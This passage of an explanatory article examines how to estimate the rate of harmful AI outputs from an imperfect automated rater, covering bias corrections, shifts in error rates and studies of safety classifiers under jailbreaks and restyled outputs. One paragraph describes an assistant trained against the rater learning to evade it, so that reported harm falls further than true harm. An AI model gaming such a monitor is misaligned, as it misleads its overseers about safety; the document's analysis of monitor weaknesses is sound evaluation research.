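The left side is m times the variance of the human-only estimate, and the right side is m times the variance of the corrected estimate. For smaller m, the proposition adds a safety margin because the numbers of positives and negatives among the labels are random.

If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition gives a range of prevalences centred on 50%:

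| Sensitivity and specificity | Prevalences at which the correction is more precise |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.854 | None |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

So a rater that is right 90% of the time on both classes, which most evaluators would consider good, is not good enough for a failure that occurs in one output out of ten. The company's rater has unequal error rates, and under the condition the correction is worthwhile only when prevalence is between 7% and 79%. At a prevalence of 2.7%, even the best division of the calibration labels between positives and negatives would not make it worthwhile. The company would have to cut the rater's false positive rate from 4% to about 1.6% without losing sensitivity.

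Lee and colleagues measured the error rates of seven language-model judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on Chatbot Arena comparisons between a weak older model, Alpaca-13B, and various opponents. A positive was a human vote for Alpaca. No judge had error rates low enough for the correction to be the better choice at any prevalence, although the stronger judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, a different collection of human preferences, even the modest GPT-4.1-mini had low enough error rates when the task was to estimate GPT-4's win rate. Whether a judge is accurate enough therefore depends heavily on the task. People often disagree about which of two chat answers is better, and no judge can match votes that are partly arbitrary. The results don't show how judges would do on more clear-cut questions, such as whether an answer contains working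 instructions for a weapon.

The proposition also leaves PPI++ out of the comparison. When the rater is inside the favourable range, the correction is better than human labels alone, but with labels from the target, PPI++ would still be more precise than either, as the 30% column above shows.

### Tests of PPI++ and related estimators

Chen and colleagues prove that this ordering holds generally. When the labelled outputs are a random sample of the target, plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the rater is perfect, and PPI++ with the best λ has a smaller variance still. They also derive an estimator from the efficient influence function, which gives the smallest variance any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. For yes-or-no verdicts, this estimator amounts to conditional calibration, and PPI++ reaches the same minimum variance.

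Their simulations used 2,000 outputs, of which people labelled about 20, 100 or 200. True prevalence ranged from 10% to 90%, and sensitivity and specificity each took values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Each combination ran 1,000 times. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the 90% intervals from PPI++ and the influence-function estimator were almost identical, had close to 90% coverage, and were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The simulated raters were weaker than the company's and the prevalences higher, so in the company's case Rogan–Gladen intervals are only about twice as wide.

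The test on Chatbot Arena votes for Claude Opus 4 gave the same ordering. Rogan–Gladen intervals in that test were 76 to 96 points wide. Across 1,000 random splits of the votes, average widths were 27 to 30 points for PPI++ and the influence-function estimator, and 35 to 44 points for plain PPI. But an ordinary 90% interval from the 40 to 50 human labels alone would be only about 24 to 26 points wide. The two judges agreed with people so weakly that their ratings added little or no precision, so the test mainly shows how much precision the Rogan–Gladen correction lost.

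*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found a similarly small benefit. It drew 100 to 500 human-labelled comparisons, plus 1,000 or 2,000 that only a language model had labelled, from a pool of 5,360, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of sample sizes. PPI++ lowered the mean squared error only slightly compared with human labels alone, because the model's preferences correlated weakly with people's. The paper's own method did better by first using a regression to find comparisons where the model was likely to agree with people.

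With very few human labels, PPI++ can give a worse estimate than the human labels alone. Its guarantee of doing at least as well holds only for large samples, and in practice λ has to be estimated from the same small set of human labels as the prevalence. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between human and rater labels exceeds 1/√(m − 2), where m is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.04 with 600. The formula for yes-or-no labels is more complicated, but the company's correlation of 0.55 is well above the minimum with 600 labels.

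Choosing λ on the same labels used to compute the estimate also biases the estimate slightly and tends to make its intervals too narrow. One remedy is cross-fitting, which means splitting the labels in half, choosing λ on one half and computing the estimate on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates.

Many judges give a score rather than just a verdict. PPI++ is then no longer guaranteed to reach the minimum variance, because a single weight cannot capture every relation between the score and the truth. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with three score levels whose true averages were unevenly spaced. All the corrected methods had about the right coverage, but estimating the true average separately at each level gave shorter intervals than PPI++.

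### A comparison under label shift

All of these tests drew the labelled outputs at random from the target, so they could not show the Rogan–Gladen correction's one advantage. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested for it directly in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, although they had developed one of the competing methods. Their method keeps the judge's numerical score and uses the labelled sample to learn the average true label for each score. It is a form of conditional calibration, so label shift should bias it.

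They used 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and an average J of about 0.41. The first answer won about 51% of the pairs. They left the target at that rate and changed the share of wins in the calibration set:

| Condition | Rogan–Gladen | Landesberg and Narayan's method |
|---|---|---|
| Bias when the calibration share is 30% | Under 0.7 points on average across shifts | −14 points |
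| Bias when the calibration share is 70% | Under 0.7 points on average across shifts | +14 points |
| Root-mean-square error with no shift | 3.2 points | 0.9 points |

The result that favours the rival correction is more convincing because Landesberg and Narayan reported it despite having their own method. They call it "a genuine advantage of confusion-matrix methods". Without a shift, their method was more than three times as accurate as the rival, partly because the scores contain information that a yes-or-no verdict lacks.

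They also report that their method's bias grew in proportion to the mismatch. At that rate, a difference of four or five percentage points between the share of wins in the calibration set and in the target would cancel the method's advantage. Evaluators usually don't know the target's prevalence, so they can seldom be sure that an old calibration set is that close. The experiment artificially shifted only the class balance, so it did not test what happens when a rater's sensitivity or specificity changes too.

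### When reviewers cannot label the target every time

Fresh labels from the target are not always available, because privacy rules may prevent reviewers from reading user conversations or a developer may need an estimate every day. The correction then has a practical advantage, because one calibration set can serve many estimates. Fiedler notes that evaluators can in principle also reuse the set across models, while PPI++ needs labels on the outputs of the specific model being evaluated.

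Suppose the company wants twelve monthly estimates, can afford 600 labels for the whole year, and has a true prevalence that stays near 2.7%. It could label 50 random answers a month or spend all 600 labels on its calibration set at the start:

| Plan | Standard error of each monthly estimate | Standard error of the yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random labels a month, human-only | 2.3 points | 0.66 points |
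| 50 random labels a month, with PPI++ | 1.9 points | 0.56 points |
| One calibration set, Rogan–Gladen | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |

The correction is now the most precise choice for the monthly figures. It is the least precise for the yearly average because the same error in the measured specificity enters all twelve estimates and does not average out. The calculation also assumes that the rater's error rates stay the same all year. An analyst could detect a change in those rates from the monthly labels, though slowly at 50 labels a month, but not from a calibration set collected in January.

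## Why error rates measured in one place may not hold in another

The Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid under label shift, but the corrected estimate can be badly wrong if the kinds of harmful or harmless answers change.

### Error rates are averages over kinds of output

Label shift changes prevalence but not the make-up of each class. A within-class shift changes the make-up of the positives or the negatives, which can change sensitivity or specificity even if prevalence stays the same.

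This happens because each error rate is an average. A rater catches some kinds of harmful answer nearly every time and others less than half the time. Its sensitivity is the average over those kinds, weighted by how common each one is among the positives:

Se = w₁·Se₁ + w₂·Se₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of positives that are of the first kind, and Se₁ is the share of that kind that the rater flags. Specificity is a similar average over the negatives.

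Suppose the company's rater catches 95% of blatant failures, such as explicit instructions for building a weapon, and 45% of subtle ones, such as a dangerous dose in otherwise sound medical advice. Of the 200 harmful outputs in the calibration set, 160 are blatant and 40 are subtle. The rater catches 152 blatant failures and 18 subtle ones, so its measured sensitivity is 170/200, or 0.85.

Now suppose that only 30% of the harmful answers in real traffic are blatant. The rater treats each answer as it did before, but its sensitivity there is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45, or 0.60. With that sensitivity, a raw rate of 6.2% means a prevalence of 0.022/0.56, or 3.9%, whereas the company's calculation still gives 2.7%.

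### The bias from using the wrong error rates

Let Se, Sp and J be the values from the calibration set, and let ΔSe and ΔSp be the target's true values minus the calibration values. The raw rate on the target is then

p = θ(Se + ΔSe) + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp − ΔSp)

which rearranges to

p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ + θ·ΔSe − (1 − θ)·ΔSp.

The correction subtracts 1 − Sp and divides by J. The result is θ plus a bias of

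[θ·ΔSe − (1 − θ)·ΔSp] / J.

Fiedler derives the same expression for a rater calibrated on one model's answers and applied to another's. In the example of blatant and subtle failures, the bias is 0.039 × (−0.25)/0.81, or −1.2 percentage points, the difference between 3.9% and 2.7%.

As with sampling error, specificity matters far more than sensitivity when few outputs are positive. At a prevalence of 2.7%, an error of one percentage point in specificity moves the estimate by 1.2 points, but the same error in sensitivity moves it by only 0.03 points. The 25-point drop in sensitivity above moved the estimate about as much as a one-point rise in specificity would have.

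Suppose the people who built the calibration set chose difficult negatives. Of its 400 harmless outputs, 320 are near misses, such as accurate safety advice about poisons, and 80 are routine. All 16 false flags are on near misses, so the rater wrongly flags 5% of near misses and practically none of the routine outputs. In real traffic, near misses are only 20% of harmless outputs, so the rater flags 1% of harmless outputs and its specificity is 0.99.

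The true prevalence is then (0.062 − 0.01)/0.84, or 6.2%, more than twice the corrected estimate of 2.7%. At this specificity the raw rate happens to be almost exactly right, so the company would have done better to report it.

The table shows what the same 620 flags would mean if the data differed from the calibration set in several ways, taken one at a time. The corrected estimate is 2.7% in every row.

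| Calibration set compared with the traffic | Error rate in the traffic | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix | Se 0.85, Sp 0.96 | 2.7% |
| Positives too blatant | Se 0.60 | 3.9% |
| Positives too subtle | Se 0.95 | 2.4% |
| Negatives too hard | Sp 0.99 | 6.2% |
| Negatives too easy | Sp 0.94 | 0.3% |

The count of flags does not distinguish these cases. The bias formula does not include sample size, so collecting more data of the same kind does not change the bias. The adjusted 95% interval of 0% to 4.9% accounts only for sampling error, and it excludes the true value of 6.2% in the case of hard negatives. If the company collected ten times as much of every kind of data, the interval would narrow to about 2.0% to 3.5% and exclude the true value in all but two rows of the table.

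### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers had described within-class shift by 1978, the year of Rogan and Gladen's paper. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a study can make a diagnostic test look better than it is unless it includes a broad enough spectrum of both diseased and nondiseased patients. They also warned against letting the test result influence the diagnosis used to check it. They argued that avoiding these problems might have prevented the early optimism and later disillusionment about two tests, including the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer.

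The first problem is known as spectrum bias. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain that sensitivity depends on the spectrum of disease and specificity on the spectrum of nondisease. A study will overestimate sensitivity if its patients with the disease are only the "sickest of the sick", and specificity if those without it are only the "wellest of the well".

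One example is a blood test for acute heart failure, tried on emergency patients who were short of breath. Of the 842 patients who did not have acute heart failure, 72 (less than 9%) had a chronic weakness of the heart that also raises the marker the test measures. The test wrongly flagged most of these 72, so specificity was 76% with them included and would have been about 82% without them.

Such gaps tend to appear when researchers recruit patients with and without a disease separately. This design tends to select people whose true status is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice, according to the textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*. A calibration set assembled from known failures and known good outputs has the same design.

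*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, where 10% of the people tested are infected, they fall to 72% and 92%.

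In the Rogan–Gladen formula, the errors in these two figures can partly cancel. A survey of the general population would have a raw rate of 14.4%, and correcting it with the clinic's error rates would give 12.1%, not far from the true 10%. This happens because overestimating sensitivity lowers the estimate, while overestimating specificity raises it. Fiedler also notes this partial cancellation, but it depends on the prevalence. If only 2% of people were infected and the test's true error rates stayed the same, the corrected estimate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true figure.

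### When prevalence and error rates move together

Under label shift, prevalence can change while error rates stay the same. Usher-Smith and colleagues argue that this is rare in medicine, because most diseases are a matter of degree. Diabetes, for instance, is defined by a cut-off on blood glucose. A test measures glucose with some error, so it misclassifies people near the cut-off more often than people far from it.

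They simulated a population whose average level falls while the cut-off stays fixed. As the average falls, fewer people have the disease, and those who still have it are mostly just above the cut-off, so sensitivity falls. Most healthy people are now well below the cut-off, so specificity rises. Sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30% across the simulated prevalences. They also simulated a population with two well-separated groups, where few people are near the cut-off. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity and specificity were 98% and 99% in that population, compared with 85% and 95% in the first.

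Harmfulness is also often a matter of degree. If a developer makes an assistant a little more careful in everything it does, prevalence falls and the remaining harmful answers are closer to the threshold for harm. This shift can lower the rater's sensitivity and raise its specificity. Either change makes the bias negative, so the corrected estimate is too low and exaggerates the improvement.

Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. About a third of the meta-analyses found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point increase in prevalence. These figures come from medical tests and may not apply to language models. But a third of the company's calibration set is harmful, so even at 0.1 points, specificity would be nearly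 three points higher in traffic with a prevalence of 6%. A rise from 0.96 to 0.99, as in the case of hard negatives, is therefore not an extreme assumption.

### What changes the mix of outputs

Both error rates can change when the answers come from a different model, or from a new version of the same assistant, because models fail in different ways and write in different styles. A rater that relies partly on tone may miss harmful advice from a model that writes politely and cautiously, and may flag harmless answers from a blunt one. Fiedler found that raters had different error rates on two models' answers to the same questions.

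A change in topics can also shift error rates. If a news event prompts many users to ask about a poison, near misses make up a larger share of harmless answers and specificity falls. Even if prevalence stays the same, the raw rate rises, and the corrected estimate rises by more because the correction divides the extra false flags by J.

When developers add examples to a calibration set, the effect on the measured error rates depends on where the examples come from. Harmful examples written by staff may be more blatant than real ones, which makes the measured sensitivity too high. Adversarial examples, written to fool the rater, make it too low. Difficult negatives are useful for finding a rater's weaknesses, but when failures are rare, including too many of these negatives distorts a prevalence estimate more than either of the other kinds of example.

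Training an assistant against the rater is a special case because it selects for the rater's mistakes. Suppose a developer rewards the assistant for answers that the rater does not flag, and this removes all the blatant failures but none of the subtle ones. True prevalence falls from 2.7% to 0.54%, a fivefold improvement. The rater catches only 45% of the remaining failures, so the corrected estimate falls to about 0.27%, which looks like a tenfold improvement. The assistant may also learn to avoid harmless wording that triggers false flags. If this reduced the false positive rate from 4% to 3%, the corrected estimate would be about −1%, and the developer might report that no harmful answers remained.

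### Changes to the rater or to the true labels

The rater's error rates can also change while the outputs stay the same, because a new prompt, a new threshold or an updated model behind the same name can change how it labels them. This is the easiest cause to deal with, because the human labels remain valid. As Fiedler notes, the developer can run the new rater on the existing calibration set and measure its error rates again.

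A change in the human labelling standard is harder to notice. Suppose a revised policy counts incomplete medical warnings as harmful, but the calibration labels follow the old policy. Some outputs that were negatives are now positives, and a rater prompted with the old policy will miss many of them. Its sensitivity under the new policy is therefore lower than the value measured on the calibration set.

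Kohn and colleagues use a study of 212 patients with a severe cough to show how much the reference standard can matter. Using several tests together, the researchers concluded that 27 of the patients had whooping cough. A genetic test detected 10 of these 27 cases, a sensitivity of 37%. Bacterial culture, the traditional standard, detected only 8 cases, and the genetic test detected 5 of those. Judged against culture alone, the genetic test had a sensitivity of 62.5%.

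Reviewers can also create a mismatch by discarding difficult items. Two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots, with 146 patients in total, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study, which took 183 consecutive patients and made the operator decide even when the scan was ambiguous, found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Kohn and colleagues suggest that the first two studies may have left out ambiguous scans. Similarly, dropping every output on which reviewers disagreed from a calibration set will probably make a rater look more accurate than it is on real traffic, which still contains such outputs.

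Showing reviewers the rater's verdict before they decide also introduces error. Some will defer to it, which raises measured sensitivity and specificity above their true values. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned about this lack of independence.

### Labelling only what the rater flagged

Reviewers have reason to look mainly at flagged outputs, where they expect to find harm. But if the company's reviewers labelled only the 620 flagged answers, every harmful answer they found would be one the rater had caught, and every harmless one would be a false flag. The measured sensitivity would be 100% and the measured specificity 0%, so J would be 0 and the correction would be impossible.

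Medical researchers call a less extreme version of this verification bias. It arises when a positive test makes a patient more likely to get the definitive examination, and the study includes only patients who had it. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

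| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan appears to have a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%, and a specificity of 35/60, or 58%. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that estimates the missing biopsy results. Two thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, so about 67 of all 100 people with abnormal scans probably do. One in eight of the biopsied people with normal scans had it, so about 50 of all 400 people with normal scans probably do. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 350/383, or 91%.

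The Rogan–Gladen formula would turn the scan's raw rate of 20% into an impossible prevalence estimate of −44% if it used the uncorrected figures. The corrected figures give the right answer of 23%.

The method of Begg and Greenes works only if the test result alone determines who gets checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the estimated share of diseased people among those with a given test result is then unbiased, but can be biased if doctors also use other information to choose whom to examine. For a rater, this means choosing unflagged outputs for review at random. If reviewers choose the ones that users complained about, they will overestimate how many unflagged outputs are harmful and so underestimate the rater's sensitivity.

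The method is also very imprecise when reviewers find few missed positives. In the cancer example, finding one cancer after a normal scan instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a human papillomavirus test. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

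The company would have the same difficulty. If its reviewers labelled all 620 flagged answers and a random 200 of the 9,380 unflagged ones, they would expect to find about one missed harmful answer, and each one they found would represent about 47 in the traffic. The estimated sensitivity would be 100% if they found none, 83% if they found one and 71% if they found two.

Verification bias is often hard to recognise. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias their authors missed. A calibration set can hide this bias if its positives come from an archive of failures the rater caught earlier, while its negatives are a fair sample. The measured specificity is then right, but the measured sensitivity is close to 100%. The company would estimate a prevalence of 2.3% instead of 2.7%,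 a small error, but if the true prevalence were 30%, the same mistake would give an estimate of about 25%.

### Does the same rater have the same error rates?

Lee and colleagues justify assuming constant error rates by pointing out that evaluators normally use the same rater and prompt for both data sets. This rules out a change in the rater, but other things can still cause the error rates to differ.

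Using the same rater and prompt fixes how the rater responds to a given output, but sensitivity also depends on which outputs are positive. Lee and colleagues write the rater's verdict as a function of the output, so its sensitivity is the average of that function over the truly positive outputs. The same function can have different averages in two collections with different positives, as it did with the mixture of blatant and subtle failures. Lee and colleagues' simulations of label shift could not show this because the rater had the same sensitivity and specificity in both data sets.

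They attribute label shift to developers building calibration sets to study a rater's errors, but this practice is also a reason to expect within-class shift. People who choose outputs to study errors are likely to pick unusual or difficult ones, which changes the mix within each class as well as the balance between classes. Changing only the balance would take a particular kind of sampling, such as drawing positives and negatives separately from the same traffic, at random within each class.

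In an appendix, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail if length, style or type of prompt affects the rater differently across data sets. They propose the weaker assumption that error rates are constant among outputs with the same true label and the same values of such features. An evaluator would measure error rates separately for each group, such as short and long answers, correct the raw rate within each group and combine the results.

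This would solve the problem of hard negatives if the near misses and the harmful answers were all on dangerous topics. Suppose 2,500 of the company's 10,000 answers are on such topics and include all 620 flagged answers. The rater's false positive rate on these topics is 5% and its sensitivity is 0.85. The corrected prevalence within the group is (0.248 − 0.05)/0.80, or about 25%, which gives about 619 harmful answers. The other 7,500 answers have no flags and add no harmful answers to the estimate. The estimated prevalence across all traffic is therefore 6.2%, which matches the true figure, whereas the pooled correction gave 2.7%.

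The weaker assumption still requires the mix within each group to be the same in both data sets in every respect that affects the rater. The evaluator must also define the groups by features that can be observed in outputs nobody has reviewed, which usually include topic, length and generating model. The evaluator cannot group outputs by whether a harmful answer is blatant or subtle, because that would require first finding the harmful answers, including the ones that the rater missed.

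## How much raters' error rates have been seen to move

Medical researchers have long measured the accuracy of the same tests in different populations, and they have found that sensitivity and specificity can change enough to make a corrected estimate badly wrong. The evidence on automated raters is newer and less complete. It also shows large changes, but their direction is harder to predict.

### Medical tests

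Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic accuracy from 552 meta-analyses. Where a disease was more common, tests had higher sensitivity and lower specificity on average. They reported the differences as ratios of odds, where a specificity of 0.96 means odds of 24 to 1 that a healthy person tests negative. Compared with studies with a prevalence of 25% or less, those with a prevalence of 26% to 50% had 1.38 times the odds of detecting a true case and 0.65 times the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person.

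A third of the company's calibration set is harmful, so the set falls in the higher of those two bands, while the company's traffic falls in the lower one. If its rater followed the medical pattern, sensitivity would be 0.80 in the traffic instead of 0.85, and specificity would be 0.974 instead of 0.96. The prevalence estimated from the 620 flags would then be 4.6% instead of 2.7%.

That calculation is only a rough guide. Murad and colleagues don't claim that prevalence itself causes the change. They also excluded studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately, because in those studies the researchers set the prevalence. Many calibration sets resemble the excluded studies.

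Individual tests can vary much more than the average. Murad and colleagues report that some of the changes in the earlier review of 23 meta-analyses reached 40 percentage points. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among people with lower blood pressure, a positive result was 17 times as likely in those with the disease as in those without it, but among people with higher blood pressure it was only 3.8 times as likely. If sensitivity were 85% in both groups, the false positive rate would be 5% in the lower-pressure group and 22% in the higher-pressure group.

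### The same answers in another style

A change of style can shift a safety rater's error rates even when the content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless model responses as bullet points, as formal news and as stories. A human annotator relabelled the rewritten responses and agreed with the original labels on at least 99% in each style. Four open-source safety raters then judged every version.

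Bullet points made little difference, but the storytelling style changed the error rates considerably:

| Rater | False negative rate, original → story | False positive rate, original → story | J, original → story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 0.66 → 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 0.40 → 0.26 |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 0.86 → 0.82 |
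| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 0.84 → 0.80 |

Three of the raters flagged fewer responses, both harmful and harmless, and LLaMA Guard flagged more. The largest change was a 24-point rise in the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, from 6 missed responses to 18 out of 50 harmful ones. The smaller changes in the table are one to five responses each, and some could be due to chance.

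When failures are rare, though, the smaller changes in the false positive rate can bias the corrected estimate more than the larger changes in the miss rate, as the bias formula implies. Suppose an evaluator measured the HarmBench classifier's error rates on the original responses and used them to estimate the share of story-style responses that were harmful, which was actually 2.7%. The classifier would flag 15.4% of the responses, and the corrected estimate would be (0.154 − 0.22)/0.66, or about −10%. More than nine tenths of that error comes from the 8-point fall in the false positive rate, and the rest comes from the 24-point rise in misses. The correction can also fail when J is stable. WildGuard's J hardly changed, but the same calculation gives an estimate about 7 points too low.

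### Adversarial tests

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse performance. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, either directly or through one of four kinds of automated attack, and collected 6,642 human labels on the responses. They tested four safety raters on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. Accuracy was often close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. With balanced classes, J = 2 × accuracy − 1, so the classifier's J was −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma.

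Moving the raters' thresholds would not have fixed this. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a rater scores a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. The rater JailJudge had an area between 0.48 and 0.64 on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the kind of test.

In Eiras and colleagues' baseline, also with balanced classes, the HarmBench classifier was right 83% of the time and LLaMA Guard 3, another of the four raters, 92%. The way the later study chose responses to label probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. People labelled only responses that a separate rater, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, so every harmless response in the data was one that StrongREJECT had got wrong.

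For example, suppose 300 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and a screening rater flags 270 of them along with 970 of the 9,700 harmless ones. A second rater wrongly flags half of those 970 but only 1% of the other harmless responses. The second rater's specificity is 0.50 on the responses the screen flagged and 0.94 on all 10,000. Sensitivity measured on the flagged responses is probably too high, because the screen removes harmful responses that raters find hard to recognise. This is a form of verification bias, so the study's error rates apply only to responses that StrongREJECT flags.

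Some of the variation between models and attacks is also noise. The balanced subset averages about 137 responses for each of the 20 combinations, so the difference between two combinations has a standard error of about 6 points.

The paper also contains inconsistencies. It gives the number of labels as both 6,442 and 6,642, but its two batches, of 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642. It prints 78% beside a count of 1,437 harmful responses and 22% beside 5,205 harmless ones, when the counts imply the reverse. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports that the least harmful scores were the most common. If so, only about 22% of the labelled flags from StrongREJECT were correct.

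When the researchers multiplied attack success rates by the rater's precision, the kind of attack that had looked most successful on one model became the least successful. This removes false flags but ignores misses. The raw rate times precision equals θ·Se, the share of outputs that are harmful and caught. For the company, this adjustment would give 2.3% instead of 2.7%, and for a rater that caught only half of the harmful answers, it would give half the true prevalence. The new ranking depends on raters having missed the same share of successes for every attack, which can't be checked from the data because nobody labelled the unflagged responses.

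The paper has better support for its warning about counting an attack as successful if a rater flags any one of many responses. A rater with a 1% false positive rate has a 63% chance of falsely flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. Tests with more attempts will therefore appear more successful even if none of the responses are harmful.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) has a better design for estimating a rater's overall accuracy. Its researchers oversampled responses on which two raters disagreed, then weighted the human labels to represent all the responses. Their rater was 88% accurate overall (95% interval 85.3% to 90.5%), but 78% accurate on the model that was hardest to judge and about 84% accurate on the two adversarial sources of prompts. These figures are well above chance, but accuracy still varied widely between models.

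Accuracy also overstates how well the rater performed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.52, while the researchers had predicted at least 0.8. On harmful prompts written as adversarial tests, most of the rater's errors were false positives.

### Frontier models as raters

Most of the raters in those studies are small, specialised classifiers. General-purpose models released in 2026 do better on many tasks, but even those with high average accuracy can differ greatly in the kinds of errors they make.

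The clearest evidence on ordinary outputs comes from Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* Ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, were given the official answers to difficult exam questions and used to mark 600 responses as correct or incorrect. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3% and averaged 96.5%.

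The direction of the errors varied much more. With a short prompt, 81% of errors were incorrect answers that the rater accepted, compared with 52% with a long, detailed prompt. At the average accuracy, a rater makes 21 errors on 600 answers. The short prompt's mix of errors would then overstate the share of correct answers by about 2.2 percentage points, and the long prompt's by about 0.2. Changing the model shifted the direction even more. On 124 questions where the raters nearly all agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash made a few errors, all by accepting incorrect answers, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra made a few, all by rejecting correct ones.

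These figures probably understate the raters' error rates. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth when at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed, and resolved only 47 of the 600 items by hand. Any mistake that nearly all the raters shared therefore counted as a correct answer.

*UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found a similar split. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged compliant responses, and ChatGPT did the opposite. Adding examples to the prompt narrowed the gap between ChatGPT's two kinds of error but did not consistently bring raters closer to the human labels. So error rates can change with the model or prompt even if accuracy stays the same.

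### One rater on several models' outputs

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels of a single rater, GPT-5-mini, with human labels on two collections of language models' responses to prompts about identity groups. On the older collection, of about 7,800 responses, the rater disagreed with people on 6% of the responses from GPT-3.5 and 29% of those from OPT, an early open model. On 900 newer responses, 100 from each of nine models, disagreement ranged from 0% to 36% across models. The two models with no disagreements mostly refused to answer, and refusals are easy to judge.

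The published counts let us test the correction on real data. GPT-5-mini caught 92% of hateful responses in both collections, but its false positive rate was about 18% on the older one and 9% on the newer one. A likely reason is that the older collection leaves out refusals and the newer sample includes them, though different people also labelled the two collections. In the newer sample, people found 235 of the 900 responses hateful (26%), and GPT-5-mini flagged 275 (31%). Correcting that 31% with the error rates from the older collection gives 17%, which is about 9 points below the human figure, while the uncorrected rate was only about 4 points above it.

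An evaluator could avoid this particular mistake by treating refusals the same way in both data sets. But comparing the rater's sensitivity across the two would not have revealed the mistake, because the sensitivity was identical in both.

The study also compared OpenAI's older moderation classifier with its replacement. Both had an F1 of 0.94 on GPT-3.5's responses and about 0.61 on OPT's. F1 depends on prevalence, and 72% of the labelled responses from GPT-3.5 were hateful, compared with 27% of those from OPT. This difference explains only part of the drop, because any fixed pair of error rates that gave an F1 of 0.94 on GPT-3.5's responses would give at least 0.70 on OPT's. The error rates must therefore have differed between the two models' outputs, and the newer classifier barely narrowed the gap.

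### Whether stronger raters vary less

One encouraging result comes from *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge responses to harmful requests reworded in several ways, including in Chinese. The rater's kappa with human labels was 0.86, and the paper reports that the rater's reliability was stable across wordings.

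In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), the same model judged 375 responses to adversarial prompts with a false positive rate of 8.9% and a false negative rate of 7.9%. Because 64% of the responses were harmful, the errors nearly cancelled out, and the model flagged 233 responses as harmful, compared with 240 flagged by people. At a prevalence of 2.7%, a model with the same error rates would flag about 11% of responses. Raters can do even worse on ordinary prompts. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a false positive rate of 23.4% on benign prompts, where only 3.1% of responses were truly harmful. Its automated raters flagged nearly eight times as many responses as people did.

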